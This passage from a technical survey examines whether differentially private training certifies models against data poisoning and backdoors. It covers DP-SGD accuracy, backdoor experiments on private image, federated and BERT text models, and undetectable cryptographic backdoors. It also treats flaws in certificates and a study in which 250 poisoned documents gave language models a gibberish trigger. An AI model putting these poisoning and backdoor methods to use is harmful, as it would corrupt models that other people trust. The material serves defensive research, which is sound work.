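More recent models trained privately from random weights still lose accuracy. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) adapted a memory-saving version of Adam, the most common optimizer in ordinary training, to private training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting optimizer reached 71.4% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 71.0% for DP-SGD on the same network. At ε = 2, it reached 50.5%, compared with 52.4% for DP-SGD. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images and a thousand classes, it reached 38.1% at ε = 8 after eight and a half days on eight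 H100 processors. The paper cites 39.2%, from 2023, as the best result. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026), which adds noise to only some of the parameters, reaches at most 72.82% on CIFAR-10 without public data.

The networks, batch sizes and amounts of computation differ, so these lower figures do not show that the field went backwards. The 2026 paper describes its comparison as contextual, not controlled. Mokhtari and colleagues also report that Tang and colleagues got better CIFAR-10 results than De and colleagues when training without public data. Tang's team first trained on synthetic images generated by random processes. These images contain no one's data, and no attacker could have poisoned them.

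None of these results is at ε = 0.15, the value that certifies 26 changed examples. Accuracy fell from 81.4% at ε = 8 to 56.4% at ε = 1, which suggests that a network trained from random weights on 50,000 photographs would be of little use at ε = 0.15.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable under the usual definition. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied one pass with M shuffled batches. They proved that either the noise is at least

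σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the trade-off curve lies far below the line for indistinguishable datasets. For one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, the threshold is about 0.29. Below it, the gap from the line is at least 44% of the largest gap possible. A similar limit, up to a constant factor, holds for independently drawn batches.

Saxena and colleagues' noise of 3 is ten times the threshold, so the theorem does not directly constrain their setting. It matters more for attempts to certify robustness to poisoned examples with almost no noise. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. They attribute the limit to the worst-case definition, which assumes that an observer sees every noisy update, rather than to DP-SGD itself. They also note that most implementations shuffle their data but report the ε for independent draws, so some published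 accuracies may have been achieved under a weaker guarantee than the one reported.

### What public pretraining contributes

Pretraining on public images recovers most of the accuracy lost to differential privacy on CIFAR-10. Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Base, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, and reached 97.1% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 98.5% without privacy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only 500 training images for each, the same model reached 83.6%, against 90.5% without privacy.

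| CIFAR-10 training | Public data | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | none | 1 | 56.4% |
| De and colleagues | none | 8 | 81.4% |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues | none | 8 | 71.4% |
| Wide-ResNet, from Mokhtari and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 94.7% |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues, DeiT-Base | ImageNet | 8 | 97.1% |

CIFAR-10 is an unusually easy case for pretraining because its airplanes, birds and trucks resemble ordinary photographs on the web. Mokhtari and colleagues found that a large public model classified its test images almost perfectly without being trained on any of its training images. Such a classifier has ε = 0 with respect to CIFAR-10's training set, and its certified radius is trivially unlimited because it uses none of the data an attacker might poison. High certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pretraining is therefore a poor measure of how well a method learns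 from untrusted data.

Mokhtari and colleagues also tested on medical images, which are harder, using CheXpert (chest X-rays) and EyePACS (retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage). They measured AUC, which for a single disease is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. Without training on these images, the large public model that did well on CIFAR-10 scored 59% on the X-rays and 51% on the retinas.

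At ε = 1, a Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet scored 78.5% on the X-rays. A network with fixed, hand-designed filters and no pretraining scored 78.2%, so pretraining on public photographs added almost nothing. Pretraining did help on the retinal images, where the pretrained Wide-ResNet reached 80.8% at ε = 8, against 67.4% for the best model without public data. The same Wide-ResNet scored 83.6% without privacy, and the best non-private system that Mokhtari and colleagues cite scored 95.1%.

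The training techniques did not carry over reliably either. Larger batches helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but not on the retinal images, a dataset about one-sixth the size. Extra copies of each image generally helped on the X-rays and hurt on the retinal images. A defender with specialized images therefore cannot assume that the settings from the CIFAR-10 experiments will give comparable accuracy. If accuracy is lower, the votes behind p1 will be less accurate too.

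### Who bears the loss

Average accuracy does not show how unevenly the drop in accuracy is distributed. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a small image network on artificial data. Each image has one patch with either the common or the rare pattern that identifies its class, and another patch with random noise. They bounded the test loss for each pattern by the sum of three terms: one that vanishes with training, one that shrinks with more data, and one that comes from the privacy noise.

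The privacy term is proportional to 1/(Λ · γ · F), where Λ measures how much of the gradient remains after clipping, γ is the pattern's share of the training set, and F is the pattern's strength divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If a common pattern appears in 49% of the images and an equally strong rare one in 1%, the rare one's privacy term is 49 times as large. An upper bound alone would not prove that the model does worse on the rare images, but Xu and Chen also found a lower bound on the expected loss that has γ and F in the denominator.

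The theorems assume a network with one trained layer, batches that contain a fixed fraction of the dataset, and noise that is weak compared with the patterns. Deep networks with batches of 128 may behave differently. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because it follows from clipping and noise, the same two operations that limit a poisoned example's influence.

Xu and Chen's analysis also shows that privacy noise makes the network learn random features unrelated to the class, which make it more sensitive to small changes in the test image. This sensitivity could lower the votes on noisy test images and so weaken joint certificates. The analysis also shows that public pretraining helps less as the public and private features become less similar, which fits the results on chest X-rays.

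Part of the loss on rare data follows from what a certificate guarantees. Suppose a model recognizes an unusual traffic sign only because 20 training photographs show it, and removing those 20 would change the label. Then no valid certificate of radius 20 against removals can exist for that prediction, regardless of how the defender trains the model or proves the certificate. More generally, a training procedure whose output stays the same when any 20 examples change cannot learn a pattern that appears in only 20 examples.

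### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured a general limit on how much poisoning a learner can tolerate. If even the best learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate at most a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They proved this "lethal dose conjecture" in some special cases, but it remains unproven in general.

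DPA shows that this number is attainable. A defender can split N examples into N/n parts, each just large enough to train an accurate model, and the models' majority vote then withstands changes to slightly fewer than half the parts. If 500 photographs were enough to learn CIFAR-10, the defender could make 100 parts and certify a radius of up to 49. If a pretrained network needed only 50 photographs, the defender could make 1,000 parts and certify a radius of up to 499.

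Under the approximate condition for DP-SGD, the radius is also proportional to the dataset size N when the noise per update, the clipping norm, the number of steps and p1 are fixed. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of poisoned examples that a prediction withstands but leaves the tolerated fraction unchanged. A larger dataset therefore adds no certified protection against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, such as a share of the web pages that a company collects.

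If the conjecture is true, better proofs can improve the constant but not the order of magnitude. Larger gains would require learners that reach the same accuracy with fewer examples. Public pretraining is the most effective known way to get such a learner when the public images resemble the private ones. It also shifts part of the trust from the training set to the pretraining data.

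## Backdoor attacks tried on privately trained models

Even in favourable settings, certificates for DP-SGD cover only a few dozen changed images, while the digit attack in *BadNets* used thousands. A private model may still resist an attack that is too large for any certificate to cover. To test this, several groups have poisoned training data, trained models on it privately and recorded how often the attack worked. For backdoors, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label.

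### A four-pixel trigger

In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) inverted four pixels in the corner of some MNIST images and raised their labels by one, so that a 3 became a 4. They then trained a small network in three ways: normally, with each gradient clipped to length 1, and with clipping plus noise.

| Poisoned images (of 60,000) | Attack success, ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise of 0.1 clipping norms |
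|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47.85% | 0.23% | 0.25% |
| 600 | 97.12% | 0.35% | 0.28% |
| 3,000 | 98.10% | 0.30% | 0.39% |

Clipping alone defeated the attack and lowered clean accuracy from about 99% to between 97.5% and 97.8%. Adding noise improved the defense very little. Du and colleagues give the noise scale for these models but not ε. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, and a noise scale of 0.1 is too small to give a useful one. Each image enters about 60 batches during training, and in the worst case it shifts the sum of clipped gradients by ten standard deviations of the noise each time. The certified radius is therefore zero, even though the models resisted 3,000 poisoned images.

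Du and colleagues mainly wanted to detect the poisoned images. A model that has not learned the trigger has a high loss on mislabelled training images, so a defender can rank the images from highest loss to lowest and inspect the first ones. They scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every poisoned image ranks above every clean one. With 3,000 poisoned images, clipping raised the score from 14.9% to 95.3%.

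Noise helped more when the task was to find letters mixed in with the digits. With 10% letters, clipping alone raised the score from 72.2% to 77.8%, and adding noise ten times the clipping norm raised it to 97.1%.

Du and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much higher the loss is on outliers than on ordinary data. For losses between 0 and 1 and c outliers, the bound subtracts at least 2(e^(cε) − 1). With 600 poisoned images, the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.0007, so the theorem does not explain the experimental results.

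### Why several poisoned examples are harder to stop

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) measured the gradients that clipping acts on. They added a white square to copies of Fashion-MNIST images, labelled the copies as coats and retrained a network on the enlarged dataset. At first the patched images had much larger gradients than the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned the patch. Clipping therefore reduces the influence of poisoned examples most at the start of retraining, when they would otherwise change the model most.

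The main defence tests used attacks without a trigger. In one, the attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled example so that the retrained model misclassifies one chosen test input. On a dataset of shopping records, a single poisoned example succeeded against 46.6% of targets after ordinary training and 9.3% after clipping gradients to a norm of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the same clipping norm reduced success from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise of 0.4 times the clipping norm kept success at 21% and reduced the accuracy loss to 15%.

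Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could use several poisoned examples. On the shopping records, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, although the attacker needed about five examples on average instead of one. Noise of 0.4 reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that several clipped gradients in one batch can still add up, which is also why the certified guarantee weakens as R grows.

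Clipping made one attack more damaging. The attacker added 4,320 examples to 10,800 clean clothing images, and 3,970 of the additions were copies of a single coat image. The attack cut the model's accuracy by 17.8% under ordinary training and by 21.7% with a clipping norm of 2. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because the copies are so conspicuous, but identical copies are close to the worst case in the privacy proof.

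### Privacy or clipping

These results leave open whether differential privacy itself protects the model. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that the protection comes instead from robust training techniques such as clipping. They tested a form of private logistic regression that adds noise to the training objective and does not clip gradients. The attacker replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of a test image, so this attack had no trigger either.

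The vulnerability score is based on the loss on the target image. A score of 0 means the loss is as low as for an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 means the defence makes no difference to the attack. On MNIST's 3s and 5s, the median score worsened as privacy got stronger, from 9.2 at ε = 2 to 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5. Accuracy also fell, from about 100% without privacy to 91.4% at ε = 0.5.

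The score counts any increase in loss against the defence, including any that the noise would have caused without an attack. A private model can therefore score badly even if poisoning its data changes it very little. For this reason, Oprea and Jagielski note that their results do not contradict those of Ma and colleagues, who compared private models trained on clean and poisoned data. The total loss still matters to a defender choosing between private and ordinary training. The images that were easiest to poison were also the ones private models most often misclassified.

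Clipping without noise did better in Oprea and Jagielski's tests, but not reliably. It beat ordinary training on 45% of targets with a clipping norm of 0.1, 60% with 0.2 and 50% with 0.4.

Noise matters more in experiments on text. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) poisoned less than 0.5% of the training data by putting the phrase "differential privacy" in front of texts and changing their labels. They fine-tuned the language model BERT with clipping, noise or both. To calculate the attack's success rate, they subtracted the errors that the model makes on the same texts without the trigger.

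| Task (BERT) | Success, clipping only | Success, noise only | Success, both | Clean accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
| Question types (TREC) | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

On DBPedia, neither clipping nor noise worked alone at these settings, but together they more than halved the attack's success rate without reducing accuracy. On TREC, accuracy was about five points lower with both than with clipping alone. The noise was between 0.005 and 0.1 times the clipping norm, again far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. On a smaller convolutional network trained on DBPedia, stronger clipping without noise reduced the success rate from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by half a point.

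The experiments mostly support Oprea and Jagielski on small attacks, since clipping often stops these attacks even when training gives no privacy guarantee. Noise matters more when many poisoned gradients point the same way, and a robustness certificate requires both clipping and noise. There is little evidence on language models. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so the results on it may not carry over to the much larger generative models in use in 2026.

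### Separate teachers and private labels

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong compared DP-SGD with PATE and label privacy. PATE splits the private data into disjoint parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for unlabelled public examples, and a "student" model trains on those examples with the winning labels. Adding noise to the votes makes the student private. Label privacy protects the labels but not the images, so it usually needs less noise. Razmi and colleagues tested two label privacy methods: ALIBI, which adds noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones during training, and LP-2ST, which randomly replaces some labels with other likely classes.

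The CIFAR-10 experiments trained only the final layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network. The attacker put a 4 × 4 patch on 2,500 images, half of one class, and gave them the label of another class. The model trained without differential privacy had an accuracy of 91.24% and an attack success rate of 98.1%. With DP-SGD, more noise reduced both. The attack's success rate also depended on the clipping norm, the optimizer and the learning rate, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

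PATE without noise gave the best combination of accuracy and robustness but is not private. Razmi and colleagues attribute its protection to the separate teachers. Each teacher has little data and learns the backdoor less reliably, so the teachers often disagree about triggered images. A voting threshold then removes examples on which too few teachers agree from the student's training data. Raising the threshold reduced attack success with little loss of accuracy.

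PATE splits its data as Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) does, but DPA's certificate cannot explain this result because it requires most of the parts to be clean. With 200 teachers and 40,000 private images, each teacher has 200 images. If the split is random, about ten of those are poisoned, so hardly any parts are clean. PATE worked because the teachers disagreed, and no proof guarantees that they would disagree with other data or triggers.

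Razmi and colleagues also tried a weaker attack that poisoned 10% of the class (500 images) and looked for the largest ε at which its success rate stayed at or below 1%.

| Method | Largest ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE | no privacy needed | 85.02% | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.53% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% | 58 s |

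ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time, but its ε covers only label privacy. Label privacy compares the poisoned dataset with one that contains the same patched images under their true labels, so it gives no guarantee against a clean-label attack.

### Attacks on federated learning

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro tested instance-level privacy with noise added by the participants, which they call local, and user-level privacy with noise added by the server, which they call central. Their attacker changed only one corner pixel in each of its digit images, to black or white, relabelled the images as 0, and enlarged its update to outweigh the honest participants' updates.

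| Defence (EMNIST digits, one attacker per round) | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping updates to 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping updates to 5, with a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping updates to 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |

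The paper gives both accuracy figures for local privacy at ε = 3. Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central differential privacy both defend better than clipping alone. On EMNIST, both did defend better than clipping with the looser norm, but clipping with the tighter norm defended almost as well as central privacy at ε = 3 and kept about 12 more points of accuracy.

The evidence that noise helps is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the attacker labelled red cars as cats. Clipping alone reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 26%, while central privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8%, with model accuracy at 78%. Naseri and colleagues report only one clipping norm for this test, so tighter clipping might have worked as well as central privacy. Private training was least effective on a word-prediction model trained on Reddit comments, where central privacy at ε = 1.2 reduced the success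 rates of the attacker's three planted sentences from about 80% to between 39% and 50%.

More attackers also weakened the defence. In an EMNIST experiment with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, central differential privacy at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 67% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Local differential privacy depends on the attackers' cooperation, since the backdoor succeeded more often when only the honest participants added noise.

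### Why models resist more than the proof allows

In Razmi and colleagues' experiment, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1% with 500 poisoned images. If δ = 10⁻⁵ and changes to the training data act like shifts of a Gaussian, adding or removing one image can shift it by about 0.5 standard deviations. Even if 1,000 trained models all agreed on a prediction, the certificate would then cover only four added or removed images, or two replaced ones.

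Part of this gap arises because the proof assumes that poisoned gradients keep their full clipped length at every step, whereas the gradients of Hong and colleagues' patched images shrank during training. Suppose that, in the CIFAR-10 setting from the earlier calculations, poisoned gradients had full length for the first tenth of training and then vanished. Because the squares of the shifts at each step add up, the total shift would be about a third of the worst case, and the radius at p1 = 0.9 would rise from 26 to 84 examples. A defender cannot certify this larger radius, because an attacker could choose images that the model never fits, such as copies with contradictory labels.

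The proof also accounts for the noisy result of every training step, although later updates may largely erase the effect of a poisoned example from an early batch. It is difficult to bound how much of that effect remains in a deep network.

Some of the gap between the certificates and the experiments may arise because each experiment tries only one attack, rather than because the proof is loose. A fixed patch is not designed to get past clipping, and the attack with thousands of identical coats shows that clipping can fail. The measures also differ, since a certificate rules out any change of label, while an experiment counts an attack as failed if the trigger produces a wrong label that isn't the one the attacker chose.

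### Measuring the slack with poisoned data

Privacy audits can help separate a loose proof from a weak attack. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used new poisoning attacks to test whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its analysis guarantees. An auditor trains many models with the poisoned examples and many without, and checks how often the attack's effect appears in each group. If it appears with probability s in the first group and b in the second, and k examples differ, group privacy with a negligible δ implies

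ε ≥ ln(s/b)/k.

For example, if eight poisoned examples raise the probability from 1% to 50%, ε must be at least 0.49. If the analysis gives ε = 4, the true value is between 0.49 and 4. A stronger attack could raise the lower bound, and a better proof could reduce the upper one. The number of models also limits how high a lower bound an audit can establish. With one poisoned example and 1,000 models in each group, even a perfect attack shows only that ε is at least about 5.8, using 95% confidence bounds on the two rates.

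Naseri and colleagues' experiments on membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, give a rough idea of how loose the privacy guarantee is. On CIFAR-100, central privacy at ε = 5.8 reduced the attacker's accuracy from 75% to 52%, while random guessing gives 50%. The guarantee alone would allow more than 99%. In terms of Gaussian shifts, 52% accuracy corresponds to about 0.1, and ε = 5.8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ to about 1.3. If these figures are taken at face value, the guarantee overstates the leakage by at most a factor of 13, because a better attack could only reveal more.

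A factor of 13 would not explain Razmi and colleagues' result. Each image's influence would have to be about 200 times smaller than the worst case for 500 replaced images to stay within the shift that 1,000 unanimous models can certify. The comparison is tentative because the two experiments use different systems and the membership figure is an average over records, but it suggests that the patch attack's failure reflects both a weak attack and a loose proof.

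*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) audited DP-SGD and found that attacks reached the theoretical limit when the attacker had every power the analysis allows, but were much weaker under realistic restrictions. More precise accounting therefore cannot close the gap between the limit and realistic attacks. A defender whose proof relied on one of those restrictions would have to be sure that it holds.

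## What a certificate covers and what it does not

A certificate covers every attack within its budget, whereas an experiment shows that particular attacks failed on particular models. The certificate applies to only one prediction, and it holds only if the data, the code and the random draws meet the conditions of the proof.

### The exact claim

A joint certificate with budget (R, ρ) guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label for one image will not change under up to R changes to the training set combined with a trigger of norm up to ρ. The guarantee can fail with a small probability α, such as 0.001.

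The error probability α covers only sampling error in the vote estimates, not coding errors or false assumptions, so α = 0.001 does not mean that the system is safe with 99.9% probability. This probability also assumes that the image was fixed before the models voted. An attacker who can query the finished models can search for images on which they agree by chance. If one image in a thousand gets a false certificate, a search through a million images could find a thousand of them.

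A certified label can still be wrong, and many images have no certificate. If 70% of test images have certificates, an attacker who can choose the image will choose from the other 30%.

### One released model

The certificate describes a vote over many training runs, but a company usually releases one model. In the CIFAR-10 setting from the earlier calculations, with two classes and p1 = 0.9, an attack that changes 26 examples can reduce the share of training runs that produce the right label to about 52%. The majority label stays the same, but a single model would have about a 48% chance of being wrong.

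The same approximation gives a guarantee for one model at a smaller radius. If p1 = 0.999, a new training run still has at least a 99% chance of giving the right label after an attacker changes 15 training examples. To establish p1 = 0.999, the defender would have to train about 6,900 models that all agree. The 99% figure applies only before training. Once the model is public, anyone with a copy can look for images that it gets wrong.

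### The size of the trigger

In one MNIST experiment, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* allows changes to the test image with a norm of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch that turns nine pixels from black to white has norm √9 = 3, which is 15 times the limit. A change of norm 0.2 can shift nine pixels by 17 of 255 grey levels each, or all 784 pixels by less than 2 levels each.

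Certifying against the patch would take much more noise. With 1,000 unanimous models, the largest certifiable trigger is about 2.5 times the noise scale, so each pixel would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The noise vector would then have a length of about 34, which is more than the distance of 28 between an all-black image and an all-white one. A network can still classify some digits correctly with this much noise, but the models would agree less often.

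Euclidean distance works well for measuring faint changes but poorly for small, bright patches. BagFlip instead counts changed pixels, so a nine-pixel patch has size 9 however bright it is. Some triggers involve no change to the image at all. In Naseri and colleagues' attack, the attacker labelled red cars as cats, so any ordinary photograph of a red car became a trigger.

A training-only certificate for the patched image holds however large the patch is, but it helps only if the patch would not change a clean model's prediction. The nine white pixels probably would not change it if they were in the corner of a 7. If they close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9, the certificate does not help, because a clean model would misclassify the image too.

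If an attacker plants a backdoor with at most R examples and it changes the label of the patched image, no valid certificate of radius R exists for that image. A defender who accepts only certified answers will then reject the false label, except with probability α, but the attacker will still have prevented the defender from getting an answer.

### Pretrained weights and training settings

The proof treats everything except the listed training set and the test image as fixed. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, the fixed parts include the weights pretrained on ImageNet. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in those weights, every model starts with it, and training on clean CIFAR-10 data may not remove it. All the models may then give a triggered image the attacker's label, and because they agree, the training-only certificate for that label will have a large radius. The proof would still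 be correct, since no small change to the CIFAR-10 data could alter the label.

A joint certificate for the plain image holds for any fixed starting weights, so a trigger of norm at most ρ cannot change the certified label, even if the backdoor came from pretraining.

Privacy guarantees have the same gap. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. The paper warns that private fine-tuning alone leaves the pretraining data unprotected and can create a false sense of security.

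An attacker can also influence the choice of training settings. Suppose a defender tries 50 combinations of learning rate, clipping norm and training length on the poisoned data and keeps the best. The attacker may affect which combination is chosen, and the certificate for the chosen run does not account for this. The defender can instead treat all 50 runs as a single private procedure. If each run causes the same shift, the total shift is √50 ≈ 7 times as large, and the radius at p1 = 0.9 falls from 26 to 3. Every vote then requires 50 training runs, and the defender must compare them on data that the attacker cannot touch. The defender can avoid the smaller radius by choosing the settings in advance or on separate trusted data.

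### Dishonest trainers and known random draws

A dishonest trainer can skip the private algorithm and build in a backdoor directly. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that testing the finished model cannot rule this out. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. Only someone with the secret key can make an input that passes the check, so no efficient test that only queries the model can find such an input. For some simple kinds of model, they hid the backdoor even from people who can read all the parameters, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

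A buyer can rerun the training or ask for evidence that the prescribed program ran, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* aims to provide. This evidence doesn't show that the program is differentially private, so the buyer still has to check that.

The random draws must stay secret until the training data are final. If a defender publishes the random seed before collecting the data, the attacker can calculate the noise in advance. Training is then deterministic, so the attacker can try poisoned examples until one works.

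The certificate loses most of its radius even if the attacker knows only which photographs are in each batch. In the CIFAR-10 setting, each photograph enters eight batches on average. If the attacker knows which ones, a photograph can shift the run by √8/3 ≈ 0.94 standard deviations instead of 0.048, and the radius at p1 = 0.9 falls from 26 to 1.

### Shuffled batches

Most programs shuffle the data and split them into equal batches, but the usual accounting assumes independent draws (Poisson sampling). *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

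| Noise, in clipping norms | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

With noise of 0.5, reading the data in a fixed order gives ε ≈ 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection.

The leak comes from the fixed batch size. Suppose every example except one has a clipped gradient of −1 in some direction, and the odd example has +1. In batches of b examples, an ordinary batch sums to −b and the batch with the odd example sums to −b + 2. If a blank with zero gradient replaces the odd example, that batch sums to −b + 1. The other batches reveal the normal sum, so an observer only has to judge whether one batch differs from it by 2 or by 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, those differences are four and two standard deviations. Under Poisson sampling, the batch sizes vary, and the other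 batches carry no information about where the odd example is.

This can produce a false certificate. The probability that some batch lies more than 4.1 standard deviations above the normal sum is about 20% with the blank and 56% with the odd example. If a worst-case classifier changed its label whenever this happened, that one training example would change the majority label. Poisson accounting would put the change in probability at no more than about 4 percentage points and so certify the prediction. These percentages are illustrative calculations from the published settings, and Chua and colleagues did not report them.

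*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that substantial gaps remain when training makes several passes. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited trained models and found leakage of up to four times the claimed ε. For a small image network trained on Fashion-MNIST with shuffled batches of 100 and a claimed ε of 1, the audit showed that ε was at least 3.46. If both values described Gaussian shifts with δ = 10⁻⁵, the radius at p1 = 0.9 would fall from 4 to 1. With batches of 1,000, the audit found a lower bound of only 0.96, so it revealed no violation.

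Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly, either mixing only part of the data at a time or forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. Annamalai and colleagues found these variants in 2.6% of public code repositories for ordinary, non-private training. At a claimed ε of 0.1, their audits measured an ε of 0.29 for partial shuffling and 1.00 for batch shuffling.

A defender who has already trained on shuffled data can still get a valid certificate from fixed-order accounting, because shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. In the CIFAR-10 setting, this accounting gives a shift of 0.94 per example. At p1 = 0.9, the certificate covers one photograph that the attacker turns into a blank, but none that the attacker replaces with another image.

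It is better to use Poisson sampling, as the proof requires. Opacus, the library that Saxena and colleagues used, supports it, and *Scalable DP-SGD* gives a way to do it on large datasets with parallel computation. Google trained VaultGemma with a close approximation that pads small batches and trims large ones to a fixed size. Padding made up less than 2% of the total batch size. However, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

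### Faulty code

A program can sample correctly and still have a bug that breaks the guarantee. According to Annamalai and colleagues, bugs in DP-SGD implementations have greatly weakened the protection and made realistic privacy attacks possible.

A training program could mistakenly clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. In the CIFAR-10 setting, a poisoned image with an enormous gradient could then reverse the direction of the clipped average. This would move the average by up to 2 in a single step, which is about 85 times the noise's standard deviation of about 0.023. The program would still run normally and report the same ε.

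An audit can expose a bug in the code, but it only gives a lower bound on ε, so passing an audit does not prove that the code is correct.

### When participants add the noise

Under local differential privacy, participants add the noise themselves, so they do not have to trust the server, but an attacker can leave the noise out.

In a simple protocol called randomized response, each participant holds a 0 or a 1 and reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise reports the opposite. The server knows this probability and rescales the reports to estimate the true number of 1s. A malicious participant who always reports 1 then counts as much as

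e^ε/(e^ε − 1)

honest participants who hold a 1. This is about 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy therefore gives the attacker more influence, whereas in central private training it gives the attacker less.

Albert Cheu, Adam Smith and Jonathan Ullman showed in 2019 that the problem extends to every local protocol in which each participant sends a single message without interaction. When privacy is strong or the data have many possible values, an attacker who controls a small share of the participants can completely hide the distribution of the honest data.

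Model updates are especially exposed because they have so many coordinates. Suppose participants train ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and add noise with a standard deviation of one clipping norm to every coordinate. An honest message then has a length of about 3,300 clipping norms, nearly all of it noise. A server that checks only the length must also accept a malicious message of 3,300 clipping norms that points entirely in one direction. The combined noise from 100 honest participants has a standard deviation of only 10 clipping norms in that direction. The user-level certificates avoid this problem because the server itself clips the updates and adds the noise.

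### Poisoned documents in a language model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing the beginning of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough.

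The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that usually follows.

VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so one of average length would spread over two or three sequences, and all 250 would affect roughly 500 to 750 sequences if they were scattered through the data. Google's data mixture can also include a document up to seven times, and *VaultGemma* counts each copy separately.

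Suppose training on clean text has a 0.01% chance of producing a model that writes gibberish after a particular trigger. As an illustration, the next table applies generic group privacy to the published guarantee. Neither paper reports this calculation.

| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability of such a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | no limit |

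The guarantee therefore gives some protection against one or two poisoned documents but none against 250. With 13 or more poisoned sequences, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the published (ε, δ) pair does not limit the probability of any event, however rare.

The full privacy profile would cover more. If the 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has a sampling rate q of about 0.00004. Google trained for T = 100,000 steps with noise σ ≈ 0.614. At such low noise, the Gaussian approximation for one sequence is

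μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)) ≈ 0.047,

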